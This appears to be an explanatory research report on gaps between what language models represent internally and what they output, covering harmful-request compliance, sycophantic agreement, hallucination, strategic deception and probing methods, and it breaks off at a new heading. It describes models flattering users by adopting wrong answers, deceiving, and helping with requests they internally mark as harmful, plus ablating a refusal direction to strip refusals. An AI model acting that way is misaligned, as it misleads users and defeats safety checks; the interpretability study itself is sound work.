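# When language models act against what they represent: harm, truth, sycophancy and uncertainty compared

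## What does it mean for a language model to know one thing and say another?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its replies one small piece of text at a time. To choose each piece, it computes many thousands of numbers that the user never sees. Researchers have found ways to read some of the information those numbers encode. Sometimes that information supports the right output, but the model's actual output goes against it. This mismatch is a knowledge–behaviour gap. This report compares four such gaps, which concern harm, truth, agreement and uncertainty.

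Chat models sometimes help with harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At the last word of the request, the models' internal states mostly resembled those for harmful requests they refused, rather than those for harmless requests they fulfilled.

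A model's answer can differ from what it represents as true even when the question is harmless. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with publicly available parameters, is most likely to answer BMW. But in *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the model's internal states, and the classifier scored "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong candidate.

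*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such agreement with a four-option science question whose correct answer is helium and whose option B is hydrogen. The model picks helium when asked the question alone, but picks hydrogen when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)".

Suppose a user asks about the career of a novelist who never existed, and the model supplies a birthplace and a list of prizes. If its internal states marked the name as unfamiliar, there would be a gap between the uncertainty it represents and the uncertainty it expresses. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a similar case in a model of classical Chinese. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, but the model did not express more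 doubt about the invented ones. It even used more markers of uncertainty on questions it could answer, because such markers are a rhetorical convention in classical texts. Perplexity is calculated from the model's predicted probabilities, not its internal states, so this result is only indirect evidence about the gap.

| Gap | What the model represents | What the model does | What the right behaviour would be |
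| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | The request is harmful | Fulfils it | Refuse, or help only with a harmless part |
| Truth | The true answer | States a false one | State the true one |
| Sycophantic agreement | The right answer, at least when the user offers no opinion | Adopts the user's mistaken answer | Keep the right answer unless the user brings evidence against it |
| Uncertainty | That it lacks the answer | Gives a fluent invention, a hallucination | Admit that it does not know, or look the answer up |

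The row on agreement includes a proviso about evidence because changing an answer is often correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a useful model should revise its answer when someone supplies credible information. On their account, the model is at fault when it gives a bare assertion more weight than it deserves, even if the user turns out to be right by luck.

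### The parts of a model and the tools for reading them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives this update as h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)), where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is what that layer computes. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can persist to the end. It can do so without shaping the answer, so there can be a gap between what a model represents and what it says.

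Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. By the final layer, the vector at the last position has to contain whatever the model needs to produce its next token. The model converts that vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit margin is the difference between the scores of two possible answers, such as the letters for helium and hydrogen. Researchers can apply the same conversion to the vector at an intermediate layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there, a method called the logit lens.

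Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it, using instruction tuning and human preferences to teach it to fulfil harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to show whether a gap between what the model knows and what it says existed before it was trained to please users or refuse requests.

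The most common tool for reading a model's internal states is the probe, a simple classifier, usually linear. A researcher collects internal states from cases with known labels (harmful or harmless, true or false), fits the classifier to them, and tests it on new cases. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written replies caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points. The two figures are not quite comparable, because AUROC measures ranking across all possible cut-offs and the 45.1% is a catch rate at one, but the contrast is still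 large. Researchers dispute whether a good probe shows real knowledge, partly because a model's ordinary output scores can rank answers well even when the model answers YES every time, as *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found.

A probe also cannot tell whether the model uses the information. For that, researchers interfere with the run.

Steering adds or subtracts a direction, a vector along which some property varies. Zhao and colleagues took the average internal state for harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and added the difference while the model was reading a harmless request. The model then tended to answer yes when asked whether that request could cause harm. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, such as an attention head, to see what stops working.

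Patching takes an internal state from one run and inserts it into another. In the helium case a researcher would save the vector at some layer while the model reads the bare question, then insert it at the same layer while the model reads the question with the user's opinion. Let Δ be the logit margin of helium over hydrogen. Chen and colleagues score the effect as

(Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion),

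so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. If the margin were +4 on the bare question and −2 with the opinion, and the patch lifted it to +1, the score would be 3/6, or one half.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit for this analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an internal vector x as a much longer list c in which nearly every entry is zero. Its training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁, where x̂ is the vector rebuilt from c. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises nonzero entries. The few nonzero entries that remain, called features, tend to match one recognisable concept each.

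### What "knows" means

None of these tools can show that a model is aware of anything, so "knows" needs a definition that doesn't assume awareness. Gekhman and colleagues offer one that a computer can check. It uses a question, a set of right answers, a set of plausible wrong ones, and a method of scoring answers with the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

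The Volvo example has two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. If the score is the probability that the model writes the answer, BMW gets 0.761 and Volvo 0.012, and the right answer scores higher in only three of the eight pairs. If the score is the probability that the model replies "True" when someone proposes the answer to it, the right answer scores higher in five. With the probe, it scores higher in all eight. By this definition, knowledge is hidden when an internal score ranks answers better, over a whole set of questions, than every score an outsider could compute from the model's output probabilities.

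To know a fact under this definition, a model must do more than detect a falsehood. A probe that flags "BMW" as wrong might be detecting the model's uncertainty, and a model can encode that an answer is doubtful without encoding the right one. Ranking the right answer above all the alternatives is better evidence that the model encodes the fact.

### Same-pass and cross-prompt evidence

The two kinds of evidence for a gap support different conclusions. Same-pass evidence comes from the model's internal states during the run in which it errs. The harm example is same-pass evidence because Zhao and colleagues read the model's internal states on requests that it went on to fulfil. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also uses same-pass evidence for its main result, that in five models a linear probe on the residual stream often recovers the correct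 option when the model picks a wrong one.

Cross-prompt evidence that a model knows a fact comes from its right answer to the same question under another prompt. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used this evidence to build datasets in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer in all six attempts under a neutral prompt, and then changed the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers. The models answered about 4% to 24% of the known questions wrongly after the change, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt.

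The helium question shows how a model can pass the cross-prompt test without passing the same-pass one. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model still chose the correct content after they swapped the letters, and again after they swapped the texts, so its right answer on the bare question didn't depend on position. By the cross-prompt standard, then, the model knows that the answer is helium. But the error happens in a different run, where the prompt includes the user's opinion, and same-pass evidence would have to show that the model encodes helium in that run.

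When a user states a wrong opinion, the model may no longer represent the right answer. Chen and colleagues trained probes across their set of questions on the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer. In runs with a stated opinion, the probes recovered the user's wrong answer strongly, but recovered the right one only weakly from the heads that carry the opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to follow Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct layer by layer and found that, with an opinion in the prompt, the model never formed a strong preference for the right answer. Neither result rules out a trace of "helium" elsewhere in the model, and the logit lens misses anything that is not yet in the form of an output. But these data support only the claim that the model would have answered helium without the user's opinion, which is weaker than the claim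 that it knew the answer was helium and said hydrogen.

When the user only asks "Are you sure?" and names no alternative, however, there is same-pass evidence. Chen and colleagues could read the original correct answer from several heads while the model was preparing its revised reply. But the model had just given that answer in the conversation, so the heads may simply be carrying a copy of it.

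The Volvo case doesn't fit cleanly into either kind. The researchers apply the probe to separate runs in which they supply the question with each candidate answer, not to the run in which Gemma writes "BMW". The result shows that the model encodes the difference between a right and a wrong answer when it is given them, but not whether anything about Volvo Buses was active when it made the error.

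The evidence is thinner for the newest models. Shapira and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). They used questions that each model answered correctly when asked neutrally, and found that a false claim in the prompt often made the models change their answers. This evidence comes only from comparing answers across prompts. The internal results above come from open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and may not carry over to these newer models.

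### Ignorance, wrong signals and deception

Many errors involve no gap between what a model knows and what it says. A model that lacks a fact and guesses is ignorant, and Simhi and colleagues used that label when none of the six attempts produced the right answer. When they added a line to the prompt urging factual answers, the model corrected between 9% and 51% of its errors on known facts, depending on the model and the setting, but at most 3.2% of its errors from ignorance. The gap over uncertainty is unusual because it includes ignorance. The model lacks the fact and represents that it lacks it, but answers anyway.

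If that representation is missing or mistaken, there is again no gap. A model may represent an invented novelist as a familiar one, or a dangerous request as an innocent one, and its output then follows the wrong internal signal. *HACK* (2025) allows for such cases by classifying hallucinations separately by whether the model has the knowledge and by how certain it is, since a model can be confident and wrong. A wrong signal and an ignored one look the same in the model's output, so only internal evidence can distinguish them.

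Deliberate deception also requires a goal. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might say this because it lacks accurate information and is completing a familiar pattern. It might have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it might have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. They call this last case strategic deception, and they require evidence that the model has an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and chooses its output on that basis. A model that merely agrees with the user against the evidence it holds shows a knowledge–behaviour gap but meets none of these conditions.

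Other authors use the word "deception" more loosely and inconsistently. Shi and colleagues also have a category of "behavioural" deception, which includes hallucination and most sycophancy. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), excludes ordinary hallucination but counts sycophancy, because it defines deception as a signal that leads someone to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system, whatever the system intends. Under either definition, a study can report "deception" without having found a goal. Recovering the true answer with a probe during a false reply does not show that the model has one. Shi and colleagues suggest also looking for a representation of what the listener believes and what the model stands to gain if the listener is misled.

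## How can hidden knowledge be told from an artefact of measurement?

When a probe recovers the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one, the answer is decodable, but the model may not have known it. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, or it may be detecting a feature of the text that tends to accompany right answers. Even if the information is there, later parts of the model may not use it.

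### What a probe can pick up by mistake

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. ELMo can't have encoded these random labels, so a probe can only succeed on this control task by memorising which word got which label. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The network's score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could do almost as well with meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity,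 and it was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe.

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that random labels for words don't carry over easily to properties of whole sentences, such as truth. A common safeguard for such properties is to test the probe on whole groups of questions left out of its training data. This works only if related questions are kept in the same group. Kirin (2026) admits in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that earlier versions of the work split the data row by row, which put rows from the same source item in both the training and the test set and inflated the results.

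Surface cues are harder to rule out, and they bear directly on the gap between how models represent harm and how they act. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, or probes, on the last-layer states of models with 4 to 72 billion parameters to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On new requests from the same datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. But a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, with accuracy mostly above 95%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the harmful requests to remove the harm but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On the rewritten requests from one dataset, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified only 20.6% as harmless. After these requests were paraphrased, it classified 96.0% as harmless. The probe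 was responding largely to the way harmful requests are usually worded.

The classifiers also did badly on harmful requests from new sources. One that read Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench, which are all harmful, as harmful, while it correctly labelled 94.6% of the requests in a harmless collection. It called almost everything harmless, but accuracy at one cut-off can't show whether it had lost the distinction or still scored harmful requests higher, with a cut-off that was wrong for the new data.

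Some probes detect more than a query's wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for, using 220 queries with misleading surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for three classifiers that used only the text.

Truth probes can also be ambiguous. A probe trained only on honest replies could have learned either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same in every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this in a game, where such probes read the true value at middle layers and its opposite at later ones. The training data also has to include replies in which the model lies, so that the two answers differ.

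A network can also contain information that its task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks could identify the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

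### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to test this for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B, under a prompt that told the model to answer falsely. They split the model's internal state into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe reads them and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False margin responds to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

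Ablating features from both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Nearly all the changes went from True to False, whatever the facts were, so the ablation did not make the model more honest.

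A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the positions that held the objects, but patching those positions did not affect the answer. In middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

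Interventions are hard to interpret in research on knowledge–behaviour gaps, because the claim is that the model failed to use information it had. If ablating the information changes nothing, the result is equally consistent with a gap and with the information being a useless by-product. Strengthening the signal and checking whether the answer becomes right is more informative, because a corrected answer would show that the later layers can respond to the signal. The researcher still has to take the signal from the model's own state on that question, because pushing each run towards an answer the researcher already knows to be right only tests whether steering works.

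### Comparing the probe with a reader of the visible text

The model computes its internal states from text that anyone can read, so the obvious comparison for a probe is a good reader of the same text. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, did not make this comparison. David trained probes to predict, from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning about a maths problem, whether its final answer would be right. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84, while the length of the text so far and the spread of the model's next-token probabilities together reached 0.59 at best. This result leaves open whether a good reader could have predicted the outcome as well as the probes did.

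Half the problems were easy and half were hard. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a classifier using only whether a problem was easy or hard would reach an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe detected something beyond this, since it scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. Still, much of its overall score could reflect the difficulty of the question, which a reader can often judge without seeing inside the model.

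Kirin tested this rival explanation more thoroughly, using synthetic logic puzzles and a 2.6-billion-parameter model called Ouro-RLTT. An earlier test had read the model's states just before its final-answer line. In 56% of the replies that Kirin later checked, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe could succeed by detecting that statement. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only replies that had not yet stated an answer. A probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for predictions based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. But DeBERTa, a separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens, scored 0.770, so the probe's lead over those probabilities is not clear evidence that access to internal states gives an advantage.

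On 1,164 further questions, Kirin added facts about each question to the baseline, such as the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain included zero.

Comparing two replies to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation for the probe's scores. The probe scored the right reply above the wrong one in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty, but a classifier that counted words managed 75%. Over a larger set of pairs, the probe ranked 76% correctly where the wrong reply would reach its answer sooner, and 52% where it wouldn't. Kirin suggests that the model may have been rushing to a wrong answer, but much of the evidence for that was already in the text.

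The result also depends on what the probe predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal states improved the prediction of whether an answer was correct by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise. They improved the prediction of whether the model would refuse or invent an answer by 7.4 points over a classifier that counted words. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so its late internal states must encode it, whereas correctness is a relation between the answer and the world. This calls for caution with probes for the gaps over harm and uncertainty. A probe that predicts refusal may only be detecting the coming behaviour, while showing a gap requires evidence that the model represents something that conflicts with that behaviour.

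### From hidden state to margin to answer

A probe should also beat the model's own output scores, which can be difficult. The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted when a model's answers to physics problems were sensitive to shortcuts, and it beat a word-counting classifier by 0.11 AUROC. It beat a simple measure of uncertainty in the model's output by only 0.033, which is too small to distinguish from chance on 135 groups of problems.

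In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli turn this comparison into a way of finding where an answer gets lost. They consider questions that a model must answer with YES or NO. Let h be the model's final internal state at the position where it answers. The logit margin is

m = u · h,

where u is the difference between the vectors that the model uses to score "YES" and "NO". If those are the only permitted answers, the model says YES when m is above zero and NO when it is below.

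A long vector becomes one number, and that number becomes one of two words. Information can only be lost in these steps. If the model always says YES, its answers reveal nothing. Villuri and colleagues use the margin and a probe to distinguish three regimes that could produce this pattern.

| Regime | Does the margin rank right above wrong? | Does a probe? | What should repair the answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
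| Miscalibration | Yes | Yes | Moving the threshold, directly or through the prompt |
| Misalignment (concealment) | No | Yes | Only a method with access to the internal states |
| Absence | No | No | Nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

An example with invented numbers shows how miscalibration works. A model classifies six conclusions as valid or invalid. The three valid ones get margins of 9, 8 and 7, and the three invalid ones get 5, 4 and 3. Every margin is above the threshold of 0, so the model outputs YES six times and is right three times. Yet every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every invalid one, which gives an AUROC of 1.0. If the threshold is raised to 6, the ranking is unchanged, but the model now outputs YES for the valid conclusions and NO for the invalid ones, so all six answers are right.

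Real rankings contain mistakes. If the 7 and the 5 change places, the valid conclusions score 9, 8 and 5 and the invalid ones score 7, 4 and 3. Eight of the nine valid–invalid pairs are still in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. The best threshold now classifies five of the six conclusions correctly.

Under misalignment, valid and invalid conclusions would be equally likely to have the higher margin, but a probe on the internal states could still separate them. No threshold on the margin could do so, because the direction u does not capture the verdict. Absence means only that a linear probe found nothing beyond what the margin shows, and it could have missed a more complicated encoding.

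### The 1,200 logic trials

Villuri and colleagues found something close to the six-margin example in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. They asked the model whether the conclusions of 600 short arguments, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas each, followed from the premises. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning. Some false conclusions used the same words as the true one but swapped the roles of two things.

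The model answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so it was right on exactly half. A probe trained on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth reached an AUROC of 0.964. The margin, which needs no training, reached 0.887, so the model's ordinary output scores already contained most of the information the probe found. But those scores were all on the YES side of the threshold, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above it.

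The researchers then fitted a single threshold, again on 29 structures, and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, as expected from miscalibration. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

It also predicts that a better prompt could move the threshold. With four worked examples in the prompt, the mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy again rose to about 81%. The order of the trials stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples seem to have done little to improve the model's logic.

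Some of the gap does look like concealment. In the 0.6-billion-parameter version, the probe beat the margin by 0.076, an advantage that changing the threshold can't produce. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the advantage shrank to 0.010 and 0.008, barely distinguishable from zero. But on the 82 trials that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe was still right 63.4% of the time.

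The 0.964 also overstates the evidence that the model checks arguments. A classifier that measured word overlap between the conclusion and premises scored 0.759, so the wording partly predicted the answer. When the researchers probed the model on the conclusion alone, the AUROC was still 0.817. No one can check an argument without its premises, so much of the signal came from the plausibility of the conclusion. The best evidence of real checking comes from the false conclusions that exchanged roles, on which the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

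### The maze and open-ended answers

Villuri and colleagues wrote a second task to remove plausibility altogether. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone does not show whether it is right. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

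Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the audit found essentially no hidden verdict, although the answers looked just like those in the logic task. The model apparently couldn't follow the longer paths, and the probe didn't falsely detect a verdict. On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That advantage of 0.118 is larger than in the logic task, and since the margin was not much better than chance, this is the study's closest result to concealment.

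Both tasks restrict the answer to one word, so the wording of the reply can't give clues. When the researchers let models write their own conclusions, the results no longer supported hidden knowledge. A classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.856 for probes on internal states. Those figures used a rough rule that marked an answer correct if it contained the right keywords. With stricter labels from two language-model judges, the visible features beat the probes by 12 to 13 points in Qwen3-4B. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected without probing internal states.

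Under the rough labels, 15.7% of answers counted as correct, compared with 5.5% under the strict labels. Because a keyword rule depends partly on how an answer looks, any internal state that reflects that look will seem to predict correctness. This false signal can persist on new logical structures, so testing on held-out data alone won't expose it. The result doesn't show whether the internal states contained anything more, but a probe's success in open-ended generation needs to be compared with the visible answer before it counts as evidence of a gap.

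### What a threshold cannot repair

The threshold account doesn't explain every error, even within the yes/no task. When the prompt asked for arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, some larger models tended to give invalid conclusions higher margins than valid ones. Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. In the six-margin example, this would give the valid conclusions margins of 3, 4 and 5 and the invalid ones 7, 8 and 9, so no threshold could get more than three of the six right. The model distinguishes valid from invalid conclusions but attaches the wrong symbol to each, and accuracy stayed at about 50% after the correction.

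A single threshold also does not work for every prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, option order and ordinary answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the threshold. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offset differed by two standard deviations. Free replies can also fail by leaving out the expected answer words. Qwen3-8B wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses, which lowered its accuracy to 84.8%, below that of the smaller 4-billion-parameter model.

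The models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the puzzles are synthetic and in English. The evidence from inside the models is also correlational, because Villuri and colleagues adjusted the threshold after the model had produced its scores, not inside the network.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* supports an account closer to misalignment. In the later layers of the models it tested, the directions that encode the right option become almost perpendicular to those that encode the option the model will choose. The benefit of using probes to read the models' internal states varied greatly by subject. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe beat the model's answers by 19.6 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but by only 0.2 points on science and engineering questions.

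The probe's advantage on BBQ, a test of social bias, could partly come from its training. "Undetermined" is the right choice for about half the questions. Llama 3.1 8B picked it 13% to 27% of the time, and the probe picked it 38% to 51% of the time. The paper suggests that the model tends to choose a definite answer over the one it encodes. But a probe trained on BBQ can also learn that "undetermined" is often right, and shifting the model's own option scores by a fixed amount might produce some of the same gain in accuracy.

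Factual recall may be harder to explain with the threshold account, because Gekhman and colleagues measured a 40% relative gap between internal scores and the model's output probabilities. A model that invents a novelist's birthplace is also choosing among thousands of words, so there is no single margin that a researcher could shift.

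## How can a model recognise harm and still help?

Refusing a request is closer to a yes-or-no decision than recalling a birthplace is, and early work suggested that a single direction in a model's internal states controlled it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found the direction in each model by subtracting its average internal state for harmless instructions from its average for harmful ones. When they added this direction to the models' internal states, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

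These models normally refuse harmful instructions and answer harmless ones, so the direction could have encoded either harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues named the direction after its effect and warned that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Later studies often assumed that it did encode harmfulness, and that the model represented a request with a weak refusal signal as harmless. On that view, a model that helps with a harmful request has failed to recognise the harm, so there is no knowledge–behaviour gap.

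The idea of a single refusal direction has also needed some revision. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

### Where harm and refusal show up in the prompt

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed harmful requests that the models had fulfilled and harmless ones that they had refused. A fulfilled harmful request should resemble other harmful requests in an internal state that tracks harmfulness, but should resemble other fulfilled requests in one that tracks refusal.

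They read the states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Attention gives both positions access to the entire request.

At each position and layer, they computed one average state for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored each new state h as

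s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless),

where μ is an average state and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With invented numbers, a state with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 would score 0.2. A positive score puts the request on the side of the refused harmful ones.

The three models were Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. At the last token of the instruction, the average scores reflected harmfulness. Harmful requests that the models fulfilled were on the harmful side, and harmless requests that they refused were on the harmless side. At the last token of the prompt, the two groups switched sides, so the scores reflected what the model was about to do. In Llama2, this switch appeared only in the later layers. The researchers also tried neighbouring tokens, but the scores reflected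 harmfulness for both kinds of error in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the last instruction token, averaged over layers, as a classifier with a cut-off at zero. The results show how many individual requests followed the pattern, which an average over requests can hide.

| Model | Harmful requests it fulfilled: share scored as harmful | Harmless requests it refused: share scored as harmful |
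| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-Chat-7B | 93.9% | 0% |
| Llama3-Instruct-8B | 59.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 54.6% | 8.4% |

The score separates the two groups in every model. But in Llama3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful requests that each model fulfilled fell on the harmless side. In some of these cases, the model may have failed to recognise the harm, so there was no gap between what it recognised and what it did. Others may have fallen on that side only because the cut-off was set at zero, which Zhao and colleagues note is not necessarily the right place for it.

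The classifier also did badly on some new data. On a set of harmful texts from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of cases, depending on the category. After the researchers added a few examples from each category to the harmful average, it caught 83% to 95%. The direction varies with the kind of harm, so an average over a few kinds can miss the rest.

### Opposite answers to the same question

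Like a probe's success, the clustering could reflect the wording of the requests, and the model might make no use of it.

Zhao and colleagues therefore steered the models with two directions, each again a difference between averages. The harmfulness direction is the average state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the last token of the instruction. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, taken at the last token of the prompt. In Llama2 the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, whereas the states of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction.

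Either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. In Llama3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction 100%. These refusals don't show what each direction encodes, because a model that starts to treat a request as harmful should also refuse it.

The researchers got around this with a reply inversion task. After the request they added a question, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model therefore had to use a word that sounds like agreement to label a request harmful, and a word that sounds like refusal to label it safe.

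| Added to a harmless request | Reply to the request itself | Reply to the question about harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Usually helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Often refuses | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mostly affected whether the reply sounded like a refusal. When the researchers subtracted the refusal direction, the model tended to say "Certainly" even about harmless requests. If the two directions were rough estimates of the same property, they would have moved the answer the same way. The task is better evidence than clustering because the two hypotheses predict different answers and because it shows that the model can use the harmfulness direction to reach a judgement.

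The comparison isn't perfectly matched, though. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. They also had to reword the question for some models, which otherwise answered the original request instead.

A later replication had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. But when a further test on the Llama model compared the harm direction with random directions of the same strength, the harm direction reversed no judgements and even pushed the replies towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone.

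In Llama2 and Qwen2, steering along the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than steering along the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models base refusal partly on the harmfulness signal, but that this signal is not always enough to make them refuse.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

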